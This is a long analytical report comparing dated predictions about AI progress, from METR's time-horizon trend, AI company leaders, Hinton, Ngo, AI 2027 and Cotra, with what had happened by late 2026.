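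The case against these projections is that the trend may be real but apply mainly to the kinds of work that suit how companies train AI. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check thousands of attempts automatically, so AI improves fastest at tasks that can be checked this way. Researchers build benchmarks from the same kind of task because they also need scoring to be easy. METR says it doesn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates, which would widen the gap every year.

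Self-driving was the only field in METR's comparison with data from real use instead of a benchmark, and it improved the slowest, with a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, the 48-fold increase in the example would take more than nine years. Driving differs from office work in many ways, including how much harm a mistake can do, so this one case is only suggestive.

Ramez Naam offers more direct evidence, using data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Projections from METR's data give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October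 2026 than the projections imply, as one would expect if his estimates and the projections differ because of their growth rates.

This is a serious challenge, but the comparison isn't like for like. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. If the company data reflect how long an insider would take, that alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Staff also choose the tasks, and as models improve, they assign harder problems that would take a person the same number of minutes. The success rate for each task length can therefore stay flat even though the models are getting better. Four months is also a short period for measuring growth. The data are still evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary work.

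METR's November update tested judgment directly. In one task, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended work didn't surprise him.

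Much of what people do online is on the tidy side of this divide. A hotel booking has a clear outcome, and developers can build thousands of copied hotel sites on which to train an agent. The software trend is therefore fairly good evidence for the weak version of the forecast. It is weaker evidence for the middle version, where an agent has to decide whether to email an unresponsive colleague again or phone them, and weaker still for a bookkeeping job, where a bad decision in March may not come to light until the year-end accounts. Repeating METR's judgment tasks on new models over the next year or two would show whether those abilities are improving at the same rate as coding but with a lag, or more slowly.

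## Predictions from people who build AI

People inside AI companies use new models months before the public does and know what the companies plan to train next, so their forecasts can draw on more than public evidence such as METR's trend line. But their salaries, shares and reputations also depend on AI doing well, so a date from one of them could reflect better information, a sales pitch, or both.

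The prediction closest to the internet forecast comes from Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI until he left in October 2024. He said that year that within a few years AI systems would be able to "basically do anything a person can do remotely on a computer". This is roughly the strong version of the forecast, which covers whole remote jobs, but with a vaguer deadline. In his December 2024 essay *Time's Up for AI Policy*, he called it "almost certain" that within the next few years companies would build and deploy AI that outperforms people in nearly every cognitive domain.

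If "a few years" means three to five, the deadline falls between late 2027 and late 2029, so the prediction is still open. He expected that, along the way, companies would greatly scale up reinforcement learning on language models, combine it with computer-use agents, build much bigger data centres and automate more of their own research. All of that was under way within two years. He was right about these steps, which is some reason to take his prediction seriously, but "almost certain" is a lot to claim when he admits that he has no airtight argument.

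### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would have every interface available to a remote worker, including a mouse, a keyboard and internet access, and would use them better than the most capable people in the world. It could work alone for days or weeks, order materials and give people instructions. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would exceed the requirements of all three versions of the internet forecast.

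In March 2025 Anthropic published recommendations for the US government's AI plan and said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It is hard to tell how confident the company was. In autumn 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compared its statements in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Amodei's essay had said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Anthropic's blog post said "we expect", while the document it sent to the government said that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Amodei was bolder at Davos in January 2025, where he said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Greenblatt decided to interpret Anthropic's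 forecast as a probability of about 50%.

He then tried to make the forecast testable by translating "powerful AI" into three abilities. The AI could do AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people do. It could do nearly all the remote work in scientific research at any given company in most fields. It could also do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he counts the forecast as false.

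Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen before powerful AI could arrive in March 2027, so that he could check the forecast sooner. He did this by compressing the milestones of the *AI 2027* scenario into about 60% of the time.

| Month | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work |
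| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months' work |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | AI does virtually all research engineering |

Greenblatt reconstructed this because Anthropic had published almost no interim predictions. He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6% and expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row.

His main reason was that the timeline required progress much faster than the trend. METR's data pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026, and an 80% horizon of about three hours. These horizons apply to tidy tasks, and he expected AI to do substantially worse on random jobs inside a company. He also thought that replacing engineers would require beating the best of them at the hardest tasks, and that the last few weaknesses would take a lot of work to remove. Even making engineers ten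 times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power. He thought AI that can do nearly everything might arrive one to four years after engineering is fully automated.

He was more sympathetic to one objection. In early 2024 AI could hardly do any software engineering on its own, and 18 months later it was fairly good at it. Someone extrapolating from that impression might expect full automation after another 18 months, and the trend line that implies slower progress is based on a short history.

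A year later, some of the evidence suggests Greenblatt's forecast was too slow. METR's 50% horizon reached at least 16 hours in March 2026, nine months ahead of the trend he used. He had also tentatively expected that around October or November 2026, AI would become able to complete most huge software projects whose results are easy to check, such as rewriting a compiler from scratch. By May, Redwood had published a post titled *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering).

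The speed-up column has proved nearly useless, as he feared. The estimates described earlier range from at most 1.2 in METR's experiment to about 12 in polls of Anthropic staff, so engineers' actual speed-up could be below the March figure or well above the September one.

The forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 still looks wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 fails about half of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows, so it is far from surpassing the most capable people at using a computer. The July 2027 test is less clear-cut, because AI research alone would be enough to keep the forecast from failing, and AI Futures forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In hindsight, the 6% estimate seems somewhat low.

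Amodei's own predicted date slipped by about a year between March 2025 and June 2026. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that powerful AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In an essay that June, he thought it likely if AI kept improving with computing power for another year or two, which would mean mid-2027 to mid-2028. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel in early 2026 that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two, which is a wide margin for a forecast that looked only two years ahead.

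People sometimes also count a much weaker prediction against Amodei. In 2023 he told Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. Readers of *The case for AGI by 2030* argued in the comments over whether this fits with his later dates. One thought it did, because an hour's chat differs from a "country of geniuses". Another agreed but thought Amodei had been too optimistic in general. Most people who use current chatbots would probably say the chat prediction came true.

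### Computer use by the end of 2026

A more modest forecast about computer use is due now. In May 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed two Anthropic researchers for dates in the interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Sholto Douglas worked on reinforcement learning, and Trenton Bricken studied what happens inside models.

Douglas said that by May 2026 an agent would "totally" be able to apply three effects in a row to a chosen photo in Photoshop, and he agreed that flight booking would be solved. He was more careful about taxes. He thought an agent could by then click through the tax software and search your email, but you couldn't rely on it to get everything right. He said that by the end of 2026 it would "absolutely" be reliable at filling in receipts for company expense reports, and that it could tell you which items it was unsure about, though he expected this to be tricky. Whether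 it could do a whole tax return depended, he said, on whether someone at an AI company cared enough to train it on the tax code, which he thought would take one person about a month.

A month later Patel summarised this in a blog post, Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), as a forecast of reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. In his description, you would tell the agent to do your taxes, and it would go through your email and shopping orders, chase people for invoices, decide what was a business expense, ask you about the doubtful cases and file the form. Douglas and Bricken had predicted much less than that, so their forecast should be judged by the transcript.

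Douglas saw no fundamental difference between using a computer and writing software. A model could already see the screen and reason about it, he said, and the remaining difficulty was that automatic feedback was slightly harder to set up than for code. Anthropic and its rivals had put coding first because it was worth more and easier to train. He added that researchers preferred to work on skills they admired, such as competition mathematics, and that few of them admired spreadsheet skills.

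Patel gave three reasons to bet against the forecast. First, if a task takes two hours, the training procedure gets no feedback until the task ends, and processing the screenshots takes a lot of computing power. Second, language models had the whole written internet to learn from, but nobody had a comparable archive of people using computers. He quoted Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, which compared the problem to trying to train GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. Third, even simple-looking ideas take years to get working. Two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length, although the basic recipe looks easy in retrospect.

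He conceded that text might already teach a model a lot about how software works, and that models might be able to write their own practice programs. He gave a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week.

The prediction that AI would solve flight booking by May 2026 failed. In April 2026, the best model tested in ClawBench completed only a third of the benchmark's everyday tasks, and robot checks caused only some of the failures.

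Expense reports are harder to judge, because Douglas didn't say how messy the receipts would be. An agent can probably handle a tidy folder of ten receipts and a simple form. But on the messy expense claim in OSWorld 2.0, the agent submitted its report without properly checking it, and in September the best model still failed about half of all the workflows. Agents can't yet handle messy claims "reliably", and they almost certainly still won't be able to at the end of December.

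Patel was right to doubt the deadline, but some of his reasons, such as slow feedback and scarce data, look weaker now. They may have made progress expensive, but they didn't make it slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best OSWorld score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, above the median forecast of 60%. Computer use has probably kept up with the faster software trend since then.

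His 2028 date is holding up well. If agents in September 2026 could do 45 to 90 minutes of computer work with 50% reliability, as in the earlier projection, and a small firm's taxes take 40 hours, the length of task they can do would have to double about five or six times. At four months per doubling, agents would reach 40 hours between April and August 2028, and at seven months, between mid-2029 and early 2030. A business owner would want much better than even odds of a correct tax return, so 2028 now looks slightly early, if anything.

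Douglas's forecast for his own specialty was much more accurate. In the same interview, he predicted that within a year agents would do close to a day's work for a junior software engineer, or a couple of hours of competent independent work. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours with 50% reliability, so the prediction came true on time for well-defined programming tasks.

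The interview also produced a five-year claim that is still open. Bricken argued that even if AI research stopped completely, companies could automate white-collar work by about 2030, because the work is so valuable and training data for each task is fairly easy to collect. Patel replied in his post that if progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He argued that current models, unlike workers, don't improve over months of corrections. He gives a 50/50 chance that by 2032 AI will learn any white-collar job as quickly and naturally as a person. That date matters more for the strong version of the forecast than the one for taxes.

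### Dates from Google DeepMind

Over two years, Demis Hassabis has given at least five estimates of when AGI will arrive. The first two are in the 80,000 Hours and Fortune reports mentioned earlier, and the others are in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

| When Hassabis spoke | His estimate | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably 3–5 years | 2028–2030 |
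| March 2025 | 5–10 years | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | Could still be 5–10 years | 2030–2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| October 2026 | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 |

Between December 2025 and October 2026, the far end of his range moved about six years earlier. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine. But his most recent estimate is almost the same as the one from January 2025, because he had moved his forecast later before moving it earlier again.

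FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charted the dates given by researchers and company leaders who had made at least two precise forecasts. Between 2025 and 2026, several of them, including Amodei, moved their dates later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Hassabis was probably reacting to the same evidence as everybody else, including the rapid improvement in agents.

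Two details make his latest date harder to rely on. In April 2026 he still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems that researchers had to solve before AGI, so they would have to solve all of them within two or three years for his date to hold. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public pay attention. That may be a good reason for urgency, but it means his words aren't purely an estimate.

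His co-founder Shane Legg has hardly changed his forecast. Legg gave 2028 as his central estimate for human-level AI on his blog in 2011, and in 2023 he told Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of AGI by then. He defines AGI roughly as a system that can do the cognitive things people typically can, a lower bar than Amodei's. The date seemed absurdly early to most researchers in 2011, but it's now close to the middle of the range for people who run AI companies. If AGI does arrive around 2028, Legg's will be one of the best long-range technology forecasts anyone has made. If it hasn't arrived by 2030, that will be only weak evidence against his forecast.

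### AI-written code and the research intern

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first prediction was therefore due by September 2025 and the second by March 2026.

He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, the forecast was badly wrong, and even at Anthropic it was late. Greenblatt judged in autumn 2025 that the 90% prediction hadn't come true, although AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming agent, Claude Code, put the share at "pretty much 100%", according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Five months later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged in May 2026. Cherny may have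 been thinking mainly of the people around him. If the later count is right, even Anthropic might not have reached 90% 14 months after the forecast.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of AI's value. Greenblatt points out that while AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, employees estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster. A model can write code that takes an engineer hours to review, so a forecast about lines of code could come true without changing how much software gets finished.

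At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made the stronger claim that the industry was six to 12 months from AI doing most software engineering from end to end, which sets the outer deadline at January 2027. Greenblatt's timeline places something similar in December 2026. The difficulty of measuring the speed-up applies here too.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said when presenting these goals that the dates might be quite wrong. Greenblatt wasn't sure whether to read the goals as predictions or ambitions.

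On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the first goal met. Its announcement, *Research acceleration*, defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so that alone doesn't refute the claim. But OpenAI set the goal, defined the intern, measured its performance and announced the result. METR's stay at Anthropic is a better model for checking such claims, even though Anthropic redacted important parts of the report.

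### How late are the leaders?

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the original version of 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, has compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that most groups had expected progress to be slower than it was, and that company leaders were almost the only ones who were too optimistic, though only slightly. If they said that something would happen in six months, it would probably happen in six to 18 months.

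One can try this rule on short-range claims by allowing each of them up to three times as long as the speaker did.

| Claim | Time allowed | Three times as long | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | 3–6 months | Up to September 2026 | At Anthropic, about 10 months by Cherny's account, or perhaps over 14 by the company's count |
| Douglas, May 2025: close to a day of junior engineering work | 12 months | Up to May 2028 | On time, on tidy tasks |
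| Douglas, May 2025: flight booking solved | 12 months | Up to May 2028 | Late, still open |
| Musk, late 2024: AI smarter than any single human | About 12 months | Up to late 2027 | Late, still open |
| OpenAI, October 2025: research intern | 11 months | Up to mid-2028 | On time, by OpenAI's own judgment |

None of the five claims has clearly broken Todd's rule, but that is mostly because the rule is so forgiving, and two of them can't break it for at least another year. The same people look much worse on a website that scores strictly by deadline. By August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and counted only one as correct, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four it counted as wrong included Amodei's 90%, Musk's claim, and a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that agents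 would take up jobs in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are presumably bolder than average. Its results are also compatible with Todd's, since a forecast can miss its deadline and come true eight months later.

Predictions that never come true have no delay to measure. Musk's claim might be fulfilled in 2027 or 2047. Until then, an average of delays either leaves it out or counts it as slightly overdue, and both make the leaders' record look better than it may turn out to be.

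AI leaders' wildest-sounding predictions are sometimes right. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's recent successes in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd notes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the result.

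The rule is also ambiguous for longer forecasts. When Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, the date was about two years away. The adjusted deadline is early 2031 if leaders tend to be late by a factor of up to three, but early 2028 if they tend to be late by up to a year. Todd's rule concerns claims about the next six months, for which both readings give the same answer, so it doesn't settle which to use for AGI.

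### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Brundage argued in 2024 that the companies had "no secret insight". He wrote that all the evidence was public and that insiders were more confident because they worked with the technology every day. He also asked readers to trust him that the leaders' statements weren't hype. If he was right that the evidence was all public, a company leader's predicted date deserves about as much weight as a well-informed outsider's.

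That was probably truer in 2024 than it is now. Anthropic's staff had watched AI speed up their research for months before outsiders learned in November 2026 how large the effect was. A leading group of forecasters rewrote their model within days in response. Douglas's interview contains a smaller example. He knew that the companies had put few people on computer use, but an outsider looking at benchmark scores could easily have mistaken the effect of that for a limit of the technology.

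However, inside knowledge can't fully explain the earliest dates. When Greenblatt wrote, Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, were the only people he knew of at Anthropic who expected powerful AI as soon as early 2027, even though their colleagues were using the same internal models. He thought many of those colleagues expected it only somewhat later.

AI companies have an obvious commercial motive for optimism, because they raise enormous sums from investors who are paying for what AI might become. Their leaders' errors do lean towards optimism, but optimists may be more likely to start AI companies, which would produce the same errors even if they were all sincere. A commercial motive also seems to explain some of the forecasts poorly. Brundage made his most confident statement after he had left OpenAI. Legg chose 2028 when there was hardly an AI industry to promote. Amodei moved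 his date back while Anthropic was growing very fast, which would be odd if he were using his forecasts to promote the company. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public, most of whom have nothing to sell, made larger errors than the leaders, in the opposite direction.

The leaders seem to be least reliable about what customers and employers will do. Altman recently conceded that he may have overestimated how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs, according to Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going*. Observer reports that the browsers with built-in agents from Perplexity and OpenAI have struggled to find users. People at AI companies see the next model early, but that gives them little insight into whether an accountant will trust it with a client's bank login. The leaders' dates are useful evidence about the weak version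 of the internet forecast, which concerns skill, once one allows for delay. The middle version also depends on what thousands of businesses outside the AI industry will do, which the leaders, like everyone else, can only guess.

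## Dated predictions by independent researchers

Forecasters outside the AI companies have less to gain from predicting an early date, and some have published forecasts detailed enough to check. Vaguer predictions go back to at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing guessed that by 2000 computers would pass his test of human-like conversation about 30% of the time.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI that matches human thinking. Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single year so that he could compare them. He used the midpoint if the prediction gave a range, and the named year if it gave a year with a 50% probability. A prediction from 1990 that AI would arrive between 2000 and 2020 would become 2010, 20 years after the prediction was made.

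About a third of the predictions (34 of 95) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. A cynical explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make a researcher's work sound important and far enough away that nobody will check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

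Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column the pair took to mean "expert" recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Both researchers agree that this was a mistake, and Armstrong redid the analysis with better groups.

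| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that the 15-to-25-year pattern comes from a limited dataset.

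Today's five-year forecast doesn't fit the pattern. That counts slightly in its favour, since people who give short dates risk being proved wrong while others still remember what they said. A date in the suspicious range isn't necessarily a bad one. In 2011 Shane Legg gave an estimate of 2028, then 17 years ahead, and he has not changed it since.

Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why experts should be bad at predicting human-level AI has held up better than their statistics. They argue that people learn to predict well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and forecasters of human-level AI had never had that feedback. They also argue that forecasters are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take and very bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. METR's trend line is suited to predicting progress that comes from more computing power and more engineers.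 If agents need a new idea before they can learn on the job, the trend line is little help in predicting when that idea will come.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes his qualification, "It might be 10 years".

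The ten years are now up, and the United States has about 10% more radiologists than at the start. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports a severe shortage and average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The advice was bad, and the doctor who wrote the New Republic article knows people who chose other careers because of predictions like this one.

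Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates the career advice from the prediction behind it, that AI would take over diagnosis from images. Employment figures can't show whether that prediction was right, because hospitals could still hire radiologists for their other work even if AI read scans better than people. But the 2025 evidence Gans cites also counts against the prediction. Most radiology models detected one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

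Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may be right, but a forecast that gives only a direction and no date is almost impossible to get wrong.

Several things protected radiologists' jobs. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance schemes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Caseloads also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging faster and cheaper. Gans and his co-authors had foreseen some of this. In their book *Prediction Machines*, they listed what people do with medical images and found five roles that would still need a human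 in the short and medium term.

The radiology case matters most for the strong version of the internet forecast, in which agents hold whole jobs. Gans treats radiologists as an early warning for other workers. Their job was the one most obviously at risk, and it is thriving, so he thinks others can worry a little less. The argument has some force, but radiologists are unusually protected. Insurers may require a licensed human to read a scan, but they don't require one to read a hotel confirmation. Radiologists also have patients to see in person, which remote bookkeepers don't. And the single-purpose models of 2016 to 2025 couldn't take over the rest of a radiologist's job, whereas people are building agents to handle whole jobs.

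### Ngo's ten-minute tasks

In 2023, Richard Ngo used his scale of AGI by task length, introduced at the start of this report, to make a list of predictions for the end of 2025. The scale compares AI with experts who have a limited time to do a task. A one-minute AGI would have to blur an image in Photoshop or look up a fact, and a one-hour AGI would have to run online errands and do most of the individual tasks in office jobs. A one-day AGI would negotiate business deals and master unfamiliar software, and a one-month AGI would supervise large projects. Ngo thought the systems of the time were one-second AGIs, nearly one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

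He gave each prediction on the list a probability above 50%. One was that AI would beat any human on any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. This is a stronger claim than the weak version of the internet forecast, which is only that agents will match ordinary users.

Ngo's prediction failed. Epoch AI puts the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 at 72.6%, practically the same as the students' 72.36%, and those tasks took about two minutes rather than the ten in his prediction. The prediction also fails on a milder reading. Ngo explained that in another item, "any human" meant beating each individual on average across many fields, not beating the best person in each field. Even on that reading, agents needed to be clearly better than competent users, but they performed only about as well. Four months later, the best model in ClawBench still failed two-thirds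 of errands on live websites that took the annotators under five minutes.

Ngo also said that he expected most of the items within two years, and had extended this to 2.75 because other people would judge them differently. By his own standards, the computer-use item was due in early 2025. Agents have since passed 90% on the corrected OSWorld, so the milder reading may have come true on copied desktops about a year later. One miss among about ten predictions is consistent with his stated confidence of "above 50%" in each. He also predicted that people would still be better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days, and the performance of the AI shopkeepers of 2025 supported this.

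His guess about the rate of progress was much better. In a discussion of the list, he supposed that the length of task AI could handle would grow tenfold every 18 months, which means doubling every 5.4 months. That rate falls between METR's long-run and recent figures, and he suggested it about two years before METR published any. He put the length at one second in 2023 and expected AI to work coherently over several days in 2029 or 2030.

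Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, replied that growth would accelerate. He guessed 100 seconds for 2025, 2,000 seconds for 2026 and no limit from 2027. Ngo's rule would give 100 to 200 seconds for 2026. The earlier projection for computer use put agents at 45 to 90 minutes (2,700 to 5,400 seconds) in September 2026, which is much closer to Kokotajlo's guess. But that projection is for a 50% success rate on one kind of task, which is much easier than beating most experts on most tasks, the standard for Kokotajlo's guess.

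### How fast reality is moving compared with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) describes month by month how a fictional company might automate its own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Its many specific numbers make it unusually easy to check.

The authors mark it with a "pace of progress" multiplier. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, define 1 as progress at the scenario's speed, 2 as twice as fast and 0.5 as half as fast. For an event, the simplest version of the calculation is:

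pace = months the scenario allowed ÷ months it really took

For example, in the scenario, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the pace is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. For a test score, one can instead divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, so the pace is 0.19.

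In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%, based on averages across categories of prediction, which ranged from 58% to 66% depending on the method. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the two researchers considered these figures a worse guide. A preliminary update in July raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

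Some of this rise came from changes in the marking. By August, the authors had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping old items is reasonable when estimating the current pace, but removing some of the worst results also raises the average. They also changed how they marked AI's speed-up of research. One of the authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the speed-up had been given a pace of only 17%, mostly because they now thought they had overestimated its level in April 2025. Growth since then was less disappointing.

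Progress on computer use has lagged the scenario by about as much as progress overall. The scenario forecast scores on the OSWorld benchmark of 65% for mid-2025 and 80% for early 2026. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports that an agent beat the first figure on 3 October. If mid-2025 means August, this took six months from publication instead of four, so progress was at least 0.67 times as fast as forecast. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% in OpenAI's own tests, according to a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 80% by June, 14 months after publication instead of ten or eleven, which is at least 0.7 times the forecast pace. The later scores come from the corrected edition of the benchmark, so all of these figures are approximate.

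AI 2027's description of agents has held up well. In the scenario, advertisements for personal assistants in 2025 suggest asking them to order a burrito on DoorDash, but the agents are unreliable and struggle to find users. In reality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to order a Big Mac on DoorDash a year later. The scenario put OpenAI's revenue at $18 billion, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. It wrongly predicted that China's government would start merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026. Its biggest numerical miss was its forecast of how many people would name AI as a major public concern.

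Whether METR's 80% time horizon grew as fast as forecast depends on which version of the forecast is used. It grew 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters' model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on their published graph, which contained an error.

Todd points out that the scenario follows the outcome its authors thought most likely, which comes earlier than the median in their forecasts. People often treat the scenario's dates as the forecast itself, but a forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely single year, at 20%, and still put 60% on later years. When the scenario came out, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

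Kokotajlo and Lifland also give very wide ranges. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, according to the chart that Lifland and colleagues published. If 2027 passes without the events the scenario predicts, the scenario will have been wrong, but that will be only weak evidence against Lifland's forecast.

The authors also use the multiplier to predict later events. An event that the scenario placed 20 months after its start would take about 27 months at 75% of the pace and 33 months at 60%. They calculate that AI would take over coding at the leading company in mid-2027 at the faster pace, and Kokotajlo gives early 2028 for the slower one. The scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends, while those for 2027 depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research, so the accuracy of the earlier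 predictions is only modest evidence for the later ones. METR's finding in November that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research is more relevant to the 2027 predictions.

Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) marked 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 completely correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong. Accuracy fell quickly as the predictions reached further ahead, from seven of nine completely correct for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Many forecasters would be glad of such a result three years out, but this is one reader's marking.

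### Cotra's birthday party

In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. For each of five kinds of work, she named one task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by 31 December and a harder one that she gave about 20%. The logistics tasks test online coordination directly. The easier one was to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, which meant finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering food and a cake that suited the budget and the guests' diets. The harder one was to organise a wedding for 100, including going back and forth with caterers and photographers.

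She graded them early, as of 13 August, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Her wording can mislead because she writes "falsified" when AI has achieved a task, even one she expected it to achieve.

| Task | Her probability | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Win at a complex new card game as often as a top player | 20% | Not done |
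| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Very close |
| Make a film of festival quality, over ten minutes long | 20% | Not done |
| Make a passable two-hour visual novel | 80% | Probably done |
| Make an excellent ten-hour text game or visual novel | 20% | Not done |
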